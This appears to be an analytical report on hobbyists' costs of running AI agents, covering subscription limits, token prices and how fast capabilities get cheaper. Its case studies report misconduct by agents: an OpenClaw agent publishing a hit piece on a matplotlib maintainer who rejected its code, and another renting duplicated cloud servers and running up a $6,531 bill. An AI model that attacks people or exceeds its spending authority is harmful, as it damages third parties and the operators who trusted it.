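Fable 5 came next, and Parekh recalls that subscribers were to have it for only two weeks before it moved to metered prices. Anthropic then kept it on the $100 and $200 plans at half the weekly limit. *Anthropic's Pricing Reversal* (Park, 2026) attributes the change to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight Kimi K3. Subscribers on the $20 plan lost their included access on July 19, and Anthropic offered them a one-time $100 credit to ease the move (*Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*).

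Metering errors can matter as much as policy. In late August, OpenAI fixed eight kinds of fault in how Codex used up allowances, and expected the same allowance to last 10 to 50% longer. 机器之心's *OpenAI要给Codex、ChatGPT Work付费用户集体回血了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the fixes, describes agents that kept working after reaching the user's goal or kept retrying a broken tool. In some cases, this fault alone used 15 to 70% of a week's allowance. It mostly affected people who didn't check the agent's progress, since checking would have caught it early.

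On September 29, OpenAI announced that it would halve the allowance on its $200 plan and launched a $500 plan (Constantin, 2026, *'A new renaissance of creativity'*). New customers got the smaller allowance immediately, while existing customers kept the old one until October 29. According to Parekh, the $500 plan offered only about 21% more GPT-6 Astra usage than the $200 plan had before the cut.

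OpenAI reversed the cut on October 30. *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reports that this followed a dispute with users and that the company doubled the limits on all three Pro plans. According to OpenAI's help page, the $100 and $500 plans now have twice their previous allowance, but on the $200 plan the doubling only restored the halved allowance, so longstanding subscribers have what they had in September. The $20 plan did not change. On GPT-6 Astra, the $100 plan already offered about twice as much per dollar as the $20 plan, so it should now offer about four times as much. Moving from $20 to $100 a month gives a hobbyist roughly twenty times as much use of OpenAI's best models.

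On the same day, Anthropic renamed its $200 plan Ultra and dropped the five-hour limit for verified accounts, without changing prices or weekly allowances (EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026)). A verified Ultra subscriber's agent can now run overnight until it uses up the weekly allowance.

The latest correction instead reduced how much subscribers can use. In late November, OpenAI told users that it had been undercounting the usage from some GPT-6.2 requests and had fixed the error. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, points out that OpenAI gave no figures, so subscribers know that they will reach their limits sooner but not how much sooner.

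### Running other companies' agents on a subscription

Many hobbyists want to use a plan to power a third-party agent program or their own script that runs the model unattended. Providers have changed their minds more than once about whether to allow this, because such programs can use a plan to its limit every week.

Parekh reports that Anthropic cut heavy users of third-party agents off its flat-rate plans in April. In May it announced a gentler restriction, under which third-party apps, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and claude -p (a command that lets a script run Claude Code) would have drawn on separate monthly credits. Anthropic paused the new system on June 15, before it changed anything, though Forrester describes it as already in force. Anthropic confirmed in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) that all three kinds of use still drew on ordinary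 subscription limits, so it seems to have lifted at least part of the April cut-off.

Since October 7, Anthropic has also given Max and Ultra subscribers monthly API credits equal to the price of their plan. Someone who pays $200 for Ultra gets another $200 of metered use through their own programs. In the same update, Anthropic confirmed that the SDK and the command still draw on subscription limits for users signed in with a plan, but it did not mention third-party apps.

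OpenAI's rules for its Pro plans forbid sharing an account, reselling access and automatically extracting data. The company is also encouraging one kind of unattended use. McNeal reports that when OpenAI reversed its September cut, it said it would keep the extended limits for dots, its always-on agents.

### Are metered prices subsidised too?

If providers also sold metered tokens below cost, the hours and sessions a hobbyist can buy at list price would be temporary too. Wickham argues that providers mostly don't sell below cost, citing Kimi K3 as evidence. Six competing hosts charge the same blended $1.13 per million tokens for it, and it seems unlikely that they would all choose to lose the same amount. He estimates that running the model himself would cost $0.25 per million.

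Most of his estimate is the server, which costs $550,000, or about $17,000 a month when financed over three years at 8% interest. At SemiAnalysis's measured rate of about 6,000 tokens a second per GPU, the server could process 124 billion tokens a month. Even at half that speed, the cost would be only about $0.50 per million tokens.

Wickham's cost is 22% of the list price, close to the quarter implied by SemiAnalysis's break-even rates for Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not entirely independent because Wickham took his speed figure from SemiAnalysis.

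His estimate leaves out training, which he says may have cost several hundred million dollars. Moonshot AI's investors paid for that, and he accepts that it could count as a subsidy. A company that had to recover its training costs from token sales would need a wider margin. The argument also applies to closed models only by analogy, since nobody outside Anthropic knows what Fable costs to run. Still, metered prices appear to cover the cost of serving the tokens, and a provider that stopped subsidising subscriptions would have no need to raise its metered prices.

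### A ceiling that the provider can move

A hobbyist who pays per token is limited by their budget and the price of tokens. On a subscription, usage also depends on limits that the provider can change at any time. Megalaa and colleagues note that providers can alter these limits silently by adjusting how many credits each type of token uses. Anthropic reserves the right in *What is the Max plan?* to add further caps on particular models or features at its discretion.

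The across-the-board changes of 2026 were mostly about twofold, but changes to particular models were larger. Pro subscribers, who pay $20 a month, no longer get a share of Fable usage with their plan. At October's rates, that share would be worth about $250 a month, so someone who lost it and spent another $20 on credits would get about a twelfth as much. Anthropic could reverse this loss just as quickly by putting Fable back on the $20 plan to match a competitor.

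The worst case for the hobbyist is a return to list price, at which $200 buys $200 worth of tokens. If providers only stopped losing money on heavy users, and serving costs a quarter of list price, a fully used $200 plan would still provide about $800 worth of tokens at list price. Either change would sharply reduce what a reckless delegator can do with unattended agents. Limits also tend to affect those people most, as in 2025, when Anthropic targeted users who left Claude Code running day and night. The companies attribute the limits to cost and capacity, though, so nothing commits them to keeping the limits once computing is plentiful.

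The subscription discount also shrinks as budgets grow. The largest individual plans cost $500 at OpenAI and $200 at Anthropic. An enthusiast with a $2,000 budget who buys both has $1,300 left to spend on tokens at list price, unless they open more accounts or subscribe elsewhere. Most of their tokens would still come from the $700 spent on subscriptions.

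## What have individuals spent and achieved when running agents on their own money?

Many of the public accounts of hobbyists running agents in 2026 involve OpenClaw, an open-source program by the software developer Peter Steinberger, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs on the user's own computer, works with whichever language model they pay for, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram. It can also run jobs on a schedule, without waiting for a message.

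Four runs by private users are documented well enough to compare. The first three used OpenClaw.

| Run | Duration | Bill | What the agent could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federico Viticci's personal assistant | About a week | About $560 | Command line and files on a spare Mac, email, task lists, home devices |
| "MJ Rathbun", a volunteer programmer | About two weeks | Unknown | Its own virtual machine, GitHub account and blog |
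| A helper for three office chores | One day | $250 | Slack, Telegram, GitHub |
| An agent mapping a hobbyist network | About a day | $6,531, later cut to $1,894 | A whole Amazon cloud account |

All three known bills are larger than the $200 monthly hobbyist budget, and two of them built up in a single day. Calculations of how long a budget lasts assume the user stops when the money runs out, but these users didn't.

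### A week of ordinary use

Viticci, who writes about Apple software, gave the fullest description of everyday use in his MacStories article *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like* (2026). His agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Each morning it sent him a report drawn from his calendar and task lists, with an audio version. When he asked it to transcribe voice messages, it wrote the code in two minutes. After about five minutes of discussion, it also replaced an automation he had set up on Zapier, a subscription service.

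The agent used 180 million tokens. Viticci told the blogger John Gruber that the bill was around $560 and that the agent had read far more than it wrote (Gruber, 2026). At that pace, a month would cost about $2,400, more than the enthusiast's $2,000.

The average price was $3.11 per million tokens, more than four times what the 84-step coding session described earlier would average at Opus 4.5's prices. Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million tokens for fresh input and $0.50 for cached input, so the user must have paid the higher price for a large share of the input, perhaps half. This is likely because a personal assistant sits idle between messages until the cache expires, and the user then pays full price for the conversation history again. An agent that works steadily gets the cached price on much more of its input.

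Cost doesn't seem to have limited Viticci. He reacted to the token count with a "yikes", but he was still adding features and wondering which other paid services the agent could replace. The agent's work depended mostly on what he thought to ask for. He also runs a publication with paying members, so the bill may have been a business expense. A flat-rate plan would have been far cheaper. SemiAnalysis estimated in June that a $200 Claude plan covers $8,000 of tokens a month, so his week would have used about 30% of the plan's weekly allowance. However, Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped covering outside agents on those plans in April.

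Cost did end the experiment for another reviewer. Briefly's *Clawdbot/Moltbot/OpenClaw is cool, but gets pricey fast* quotes a writer who balks at paying even $20 a month for AI and found that OpenClaw would cost much more. The writer decided that the time it saved on a few menial tasks wasn't worth the price, though a user with a more ambitious goal might have paid.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

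In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, as Willison reported at the time.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces and examines the operator's explanation. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun* quotes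 the operator as having run it for "the last two weeks or so".

This operator closely fits the definition of a reckless delegator. The agent found projects, changed their code, answered comments and published blog posts on its own schedule. When it reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The isolated machine protected the operator's personal data but not the strangers the agent dealt with.

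Nobody can confirm that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. The code submission, the attack and a later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests software rather than a person. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, but no trick for getting round the model's safety training.

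Shambaugh does not report what the agent cost to run, but the attack itself must have been cheap. Writing the 1,100-word post, roughly 1,500 tokens, would cost three cents at Opus 5.5's current price. Even if the agent's research took as much work as an 84-step coding session, the total would be about $2. A smaller budget would have shortened the two weeks of activity but would not have prevented the post.

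There is also no sign that the run ended because of its cost. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then went quiet. The operator apologised to him, according to The Decoder, but at the time of the attack had only told the agent to "act more professional".

### Bills that ran away

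*I burned $250 of tokens in a day with OpenClaw*, a post on the founders' forum Indie Hackers, describes an agent that began with three small jobs: a morning digest, summaries of long discussions, and explanations of new software errors. The user kept asking for more continuity, first the last 50 messages and then relevant earlier decisions, so each request carried more old text than the one before while the agent's visible work stayed the same. The cost led to a redesign, and the user went on to build a tool called ClawPane from the experience.

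The largest bill had little to do with tokens. DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. On May 9, 2026, an agent asked its administrators to register it so that it could compile an index of the network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) quotes the request, in which the agent wrote that its instructions did not let it write code in shared repositories, and that its user had set a deadline because a key to Amazon's cloud service would soon expire. The operator had therefore restricted a fairly harmless activity while giving the agent full control of a cloud account linked to a credit card.

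InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent used the account to rent five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting services, for scanning the network at 20 gigabits a second. It then submitted the same order repeatedly, which duplicated the whole set. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. The operator noticed about a day later, when Amazon charged $6,531.30 to their card. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

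So cost did stop this agent, but only after it had spent about 33 times a $200 monthly budget. Even the reduced bill used up nearly all of the enthusiast's $2,000. A small budget limits an agent only if it applies before the agent spends, and a credit card doesn't work that way. InfoQ adds that Amazon's budget controls rely on billing data up to 24 hours old, which is too late for an agent that can rent servers in a loop. A flat-rate subscription with extra credits switched off sets a much firmer limit, but only on tokens, not on what the agent buys with other accounts.

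The agent paid for far more computing than the task needed but did not gain much reach, and the members of DN42 banned it. According to Lan Tian's chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

InfoQ also reports that attackers stole the access keys of a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month, and ran up $14,000 of Claude usage in one day. The case shows how quickly thieves can use stolen credentials to run models. A hobbyist's agent would have to commit or profit from a theft to get around its budget this way, which is a much bigger step than overspending on its owner's card.

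### What a hundred agents cost

Steinberger shows what an individual developer can do when money isn't a constraint. He now works at OpenAI, which paid for the about 100 Codex agents he ran on OpenClaw's code. They used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, worth $1.3 million, according to *Peter Steinberger’s 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* (2026). In a post quoted by Reece (2026), Steinberger says he wanted to find out how people would build software "if tokens don't matter". The agents review every proposed change and every reported problem. When someone fixes a fault, an agent eventually finds and closes the original report, even if it is six months old.

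That works out at about $13,000 and 6 billion tokens per agent per month, or 8.4 million tokens an hour. This is close to the earlier estimate of 7.6 million tokens an hour for an agent writing without a pause, so the assumption of non-stop work describes Steinberger's agents fairly well, though it looks extreme for a hobbyist. The average request contained about 79,000 tokens, which also fits a long-running agent that rereads its record at every step.

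By SemiAnalysis's June estimate, a fully used $200-a-month ChatGPT plan would have been just enough for a hobbyist to run one of these agents, a hundredth of the operation. The plan's current allowance, worth about $5,800 of GPT-6 Astra usage at October prices, would keep such an agent busy for less than half the month.

A hobbyist's budget therefore mainly limits how many agents can work at once. One agent could not keep up with every proposal and report on a busy project, however long it ran, but it would be enough for many smaller jobs, including all four in the table above.

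### What most people pay

Few private users spend close to these amounts. About 3% of US households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to Bank of America Institute data reported by New England Public Media (2026). Economists at the bank PNC put the share at 2%, compared with roughly 25% for streaming services and 5% for sports betting apps, according to CBS News.

Most of the documented spending is at the bottom of the hobbyist range. The main plans from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each cost about $20 a month. crypto.news, also using Bank of America data, reports a jump in households paying $21 to $40, which it attributes to people buying bundles or more than one subscription. New England Public Media cites a self-described technophile who pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini and expects to add Claude within a year.

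The number of people who pay $100 or $200 is much less clear. An analysis of card payments by about 28 million US consumers found record numbers of paying Claude subscribers in early 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*. But Anthropic had not disclosed how many consumers use Claude, and outside estimates ranged from 18 million to 30 million, so outsiders can't work out from these figures what share of users pay for the top plans.

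As a rough comparison with individual spending, employees who use Claude for work other than coding cost their companies less than $75 a month on average, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). These employees don't pay for their own use, yet they use less than a hobbyist could afford on $100 a month. Anthropic also expected few subscribers to reach its weekly limits, so most users are probably limited by how much work they have for an agent.

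But the argument about reckless delegators concerns unusual users, whom averages hide. Three per cent of roughly 130 million US households is about 4 million. If one in a hundred of those ran an agent unattended for weeks, there would be about 40,000 such agents in the US. That rate is only an illustration, because household spending data do not show what people do with their subscriptions.

### How far the cases can be trusted

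The dollar figures mostly come from the people who spent the money. Viticci gave Gruber a round number, and the operator of MJ Rathbun is anonymous, so nobody can check even the basic setup. The DN42 bill is the most precise figure, and it became public through the chat logs of people who found the affair funny. Lan Tian says DN42 members misled the agent for fun and tried to waste its paid network traffic, so they may have caused some of the cost.

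People who publish such accounts also tend to have a professional reason to. Viticci reviews software for a living, and the $250 post came from someone with a product to promote. Nat Eliason, whom the podcast company Bankless interviewed, is an entrepreneur who runs an OpenClaw agent as a business. Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot* is by a technology columnist who admits to habitually giving any promising new tool access to an entire inbox and calendar, a carelessness that had nothing to do with lack of money.

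Most of the cases also predate the autumn price cuts. If Viticci's agent used the same number of tokens on Opus 5.5, his $560 week would cost between $224 and $448, depending on how much of the input was cached. People who gave up on OpenClaw in January because of its cost might not do so now.

Unremarkable runs are almost entirely missing from the public record. Lan Tian mentions one in passing, an agent that asked to join DN42 about two months before the expensive one, filed its registration correctly and then never connected to the network. A member of the chat channel had noticed several other registrations by language models around the same time. None of these cases would have become public without the $6,531 bill.

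## How long does a frontier capability take to reach a hobbyist's price?

Running Claude Fable 5.2 continuously for 30 days costs about $13,400 at list price, and each of Steinberger's hundred agents cost about as much. A hobbyist with $200 a month cannot pay that now, but could in a few years if the price of the same ability keeps falling. The wait depends on how far the price is above the hobbyist's budget and how fast it falls.

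### The waiting time

Let G be the cost of a run divided by the budget, and let r be the factor by which the price of that capability falls each year. After t years the run costs its original price divided by r^t, so it fits the budget once r^t equals G. Solving for t gives:

**wait in years = ln G ÷ ln r**

For the month of continuous running, G is 13,400 ÷ 200, or 67. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of best-value models falls fivefold to tenfold a year. The wait is 2.6 years at the slower rate and 1.8 years at the faster one. The table adds their rates for narrower groups. Its last column is for a $100,000 research project, for which G is 500.

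| Annual fall in price | What the rate describes | Wait for the $13,400 month | Wait for a $100,000 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31-fold | Models with the highest science scores | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 10-fold | Top of the main range | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 5-fold | Bottom of the main range | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | Better algorithms alone | 3.8 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.7-fold | Models with the lowest science scores | 7.9 years | 11.7 years |

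The wait grows with the logarithm of the cost, so a mistake about the cost matters much less than a mistake about how fast prices fall. If the run costs twice as much, the hobbyist waits an extra four months if prices fall tenfold a year, or five months if they fall fivefold. At the tenfold rate, an enthusiast with $2,000 could pay for the month of Fable in about ten months, a year sooner than the hobbyist.

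Subscriptions shorten the wait further. According to October's figures, OpenAI's $200 plan includes about $5,800 worth of tokens, which leaves a gap of only 2.3 times. That makes the wait four to six months, as long as OpenAI keeps the plan that generous.

### A $100,000 research project

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a US standards competition and had survived two years of expert review. It was not yet in use, so the attack put no real systems at risk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in API costs.

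The same project would fit a $200 budget in 2.7 years if prices fall tenfold a year, or 3.9 years if they fall fivefold. At the 31-fold rate, it would take 1.8 years. At the 1.7-fold rate, it would take 11.7 years, but that rate describes abilities that were already cheap, so it probably doesn't apply here.

The formula also assumes the hobbyist pays for the whole project out of one month's budget. Someone who saved $200 a month would have enough after about a year and a half at the tenfold rate, or just under two years at the fivefold rate.

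Benchmark rates may not apply to research. Gundlach and colleagues could measure them because dozens of models had taken the same tests at different prices. The HAWK project has only one price, from one model, and nobody has shown that a cheaper model could do it. A weaker model that would merely score lower on a test may use up the money on an open research problem and find nothing. The $100,000 also covers only a successful attempt, and a hobbyist would have to pay for failed ones too.

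People also did some of the work, and their time doesn't get cheaper when tokens do. On HAWK, their share was small. The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was no expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The attack was also fairly easy to check because the researchers could run it.

A companion project, which also cost about $100,000, attacked a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and needed more help. The model initially responded that no improvement was possible, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to look for new ideas. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic says its staff spent several hundred hours learning the field, checking the result and writing the paper. At the $150 an hour that METR used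 for skilled work, 300 hours would cost $45,000.

A hobbyist who repeats a project already knows that it can succeed, and newer models may need fewer attempts. Even so, three to four years seems a more sensible guess than two for research of this kind.

Some recent results are much closer to a hobbyist's price. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which an enthusiast can already afford. A hobbyist with $200 a month would have to save for five months, or wait eight months if prices fall tenfold a year and a year if they fall fivefold.

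### Checking the formula against last year's frontier

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well agents can carry out cyberattacks in simulated company networks. One test has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with older closed ones. On the 32-step test, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, though neither finished the attack. Opus 4.5 was among the strongest models when Anthropic released it in November 2025.

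AISI also gave the models 70 short tasks that each test a single security skill, and compared costs only on the tasks that both models solved every time. The forecasts below apply a five- to tenfold annual fall to the older model's cost.

| Ability matched | Cost on the older model | Months between releases | Forecast cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, long simulated attack | $85 | 7 | $22 to $33 | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
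| Opus 4.6, short tasks | $15.17 | 4 | $7.04 to $8.87 | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| Opus 4.5, short tasks | $12.50 | 5 | $4.79 to $6.39 | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

On short tasks the price fell faster than the formula forecasts, in one case much faster. On the long attack, which is more like the unattended work of a reckless delegator's agent, it fell more slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 for a 100-million-token run of the long attack, but it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. A very cheap model can evidently have the individual skills without being able to sustain a long attack.

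The price of GPT-6.2 Sol allows a rough estimate for December. With the token mix of the 84-step coding session, Sol costs about 27% as much as Opus 4.5, so AISI's $85 run would cost about $23. It seems safe to assume that Sol, a year newer, gets at least as far as Opus 4.5 did. If so, the price of that result has fallen a little under fourfold in a year. The fall may be larger, since an even cheaper model might do as well. At fourfold a year, the month of unbroken running would reach a hobbyist's price in three years and a $100,000 project in four and a half.

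This check relies on one simulated network, which has no defenders trying to stop the agent. AISI also calculated the open models' costs from their developers' list prices, although it ran them on other companies' servers. Neither weakness seems large enough to bring the long-run figure up to tenfold.

A hobbyist could afford the Opus 4.5 run on the day the model came out, when $200 paid for two attempts. There is therefore no wait for a single job of this size. The formula only matters for work that takes far more tokens, such as running an agent all month, running many agents at once, or repeatedly trying a hard problem.

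Other agent tests also show cheap models catching up within months. On financial analysis tasks, *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 46.4% at $0.90 a question, compared with 46.8% at $3.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49.2% at $4.06 for Claude Fable 5. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tests agents on writing rules for detecting cyberattacks. GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 at $2 a run, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at $50. Each model tried each of the 50 tasks only once, so the small difference in scores means little, but the difference in cost is far too large to be chance.

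### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Much of the fall in price can't happen until an open-weight model matches the closed one and rival hosts can compete to sell the same capability.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its October 2025 estimate on the same index was three months. Epoch AI later estimated longer lags for particular skills, publishing a figure of about seven months for understanding photos of furniture assembly in September and six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. AISI estimated a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

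Some of the variation comes from whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that uses 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, so the longer lag is probably closer to what a user would notice.

The way researchers count the lag can also make it look short. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, when the best closed model, Fable 5, already scored 60. The 3.4 months measure how old GLM-5.2's level of ability was, so they don't show how soon an open model will match Fable 5.

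*Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), a set of proposals from physicists, repeats the common rule of thumb that open models trail the frontier by six months to a year, but warns that they are "not an equivalent substitute" in theoretical physics. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models* points to a similar lag on long tasks. METR gave the November 2025 version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released almost nine months earlier.

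The lag was already about half a year in 2024. By SemiAnalysis's scoring, DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. For an agent that has to work unsupervised, the most plausible range is six to ten months.

Hobbyists still have to wait after an open-weight model matches a frontier one. On Wickham's mix, Kimi K3 costs between a quarter and a half as much per token as Fable 5.2, depending on the host. That is a useful saving, but the price would have to fall 67-fold for a hobbyist to run Fable all month. Most of that fall has to come later, as developers fit the same ability into smaller models.

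### Renting a model or owning the machine

Nearly everyone who uses Kimi K3 at low cost rents it by the token from a company that shares each server among many customers. By contrast, owning Wickham's $550,000 server for the model costs roughly $23,000 a month all in, about 115 times a $200 monthly budget.

At the 1.4-fold annual improvement in hardware that Gundlach and colleagues use, falling hardware prices would take 14 years to close this gap. A hobbyist who wants to own a machine with the abilities of Kimi K3 has to wait for a much smaller model that can do the same things.

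Memory is the main obstacle. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice that of DeepSeek's V4. Stored at 4 bits each, the parameters would fill about 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top graphics card for home computers, has 32 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill 44 of them, or 11 of Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine for AI work with 128 gigabytes.

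Home computers can comfortably run models of roughly 30 billion parameters. The AI Bench, a hobbyist site, wrote in June that a Mac Studio with 64 gigabytes of memory generates 70 to 100 tokens a second with a mixture-of-experts model of that size, and about 20 with a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token. The faster speed is close to the 100 tokens a second assumed earlier for hosted models, so one home machine could keep one small agent generating text all day.

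In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one RTX 5090 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's index of benchmarks suggests that this still held in early 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 in February. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 had scored 144.7 that August. These scores put the small model six to ten months behind, though their margins of error are wider than the differences between them.

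The lag in practice is probably longer because, as Epoch AI itself warns, developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. A commenter on the LessWrong post who has access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model finds that the Qwen model does a lot of boring coding well but "forces tight supervision". A reckless delegator does not supervise, so a home model would often fail where a hosted one succeeds.

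*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already four to seven months behind the frontier on AISI's tests, so the full wait would be around two years. That seems a better guide for agent work than Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), which concluded that any new frontier capability would be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. Epoch AI's estimate looks too short for long tasks on a home computer.

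Meanwhile, the hardware has become much more expensive. The RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 when Epoch AI made its estimate. By June 2026 a new one cost $3,800 to $4,200, according to The AI Bench. Khullar (2026) reported in *Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump up to 30% in South Korea* that the price there passed $5,100 in August. Graphics card prices in general then rose 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). Nvidia also raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 in February, with no change to the hardware, and blamed the memory shortage (Starry Hope's *The DGX Spark and the Reality of Local AI Hardware in 2026*).

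Data centres are buying the same kinds of memory. Revenue from DRAM, the main working memory in computers, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while shipments grew about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This implies that the average price rose about 4.5-fold.

A $5,000 graphics card alone would take 25 months of a $200 monthly budget. Generating text non-stop with GPT-6 Luna costs about $205 a month, so the card would need two years of continuous work to pay for itself, before electricity. Few hobbyists would buy one to save money, but they might buy one so that no provider can cut them off. AISI adds that the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor people who run it privately, and that users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

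### What could lengthen the wait

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, and US policy is making them harder to build. Since November 19, 2026, US companies and others have needed a licence to give Chinese firms large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Reuters report *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

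OpenAI and Anthropic are also getting better at stopping rivals from training models on their models' answers. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but has not, and a source in The Business Times partly blames these safeguards. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. How much Chinese developers depend on restricted chips or on American models' answers is disputed. Stan (2026) reported in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that a White House official said in July that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling American models, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

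Slower releases alone would add only a few months to a wait of two to four years. If a developer releases a model every six months, the average wait between a new frontier capability and the next release is three months. With yearly releases, it is six months.

Weaker competition could matter more. Anthropic priced Opus 5 partly in response to Chinese rivals, and in Gundlach and colleagues' data, competition accounted for a 1.2- to 2.5-fold annual fall in price. But American companies also compete with each other and sell cheap models of their own, such as GPT-6.1 Sol.

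In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times its size. It still needs about 12 RTX 5090s, but it is much cheaper for a host to run than those larger models.

A shortage of computing power is a more general threat. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Wickham assumed that a business could rent the chips for Kimi K3 at about $4 an hour each, but the market price of an Nvidia B300 was $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times. At that price, an eight-chip server would cost about $41,000 a month, and a million tokens would cost $0.44 to produce instead of $0.25. The cheapest host charges $0.59, so hosts could probably absorb the increase. The rental price had fallen 7% since the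 end of October, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, so the chip rule may make computing cheaper for everyone else.

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) models a longer shortage. The cost of a calculation improves by 25% a year in its main scenario but by only 10% in its shortage scenario, because memory now makes up most of the cost of an AI chip. The table shows how the shortage would change the waiting times, and how they would change if algorithms improved twofold a year instead of threefold.

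| Scenario | Annual fall in price | Wait for the $13,400 month | Wait for a $100,000 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates continue | 5- to 10-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years |
| Hardware improves 10% a year | 3.9- to 7.9-fold | 2.0 to 3.1 years | 3.0 to 4.5 years |
| Algorithms improve twofold a year | 3.3- to 6.7-fold | 2.2 to 3.5 years | 3.3 to 5.2 years |
| Both | 2.6- to 5.2-fold | 2.5 to 4.4 years | 3.8 to 6.5 years |

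Slower algorithmic progress would lengthen the waits more than the memory shortage would, but the price cuts of autumn 2026 show no sign of a slowdown. Together, the two would add less than three years.

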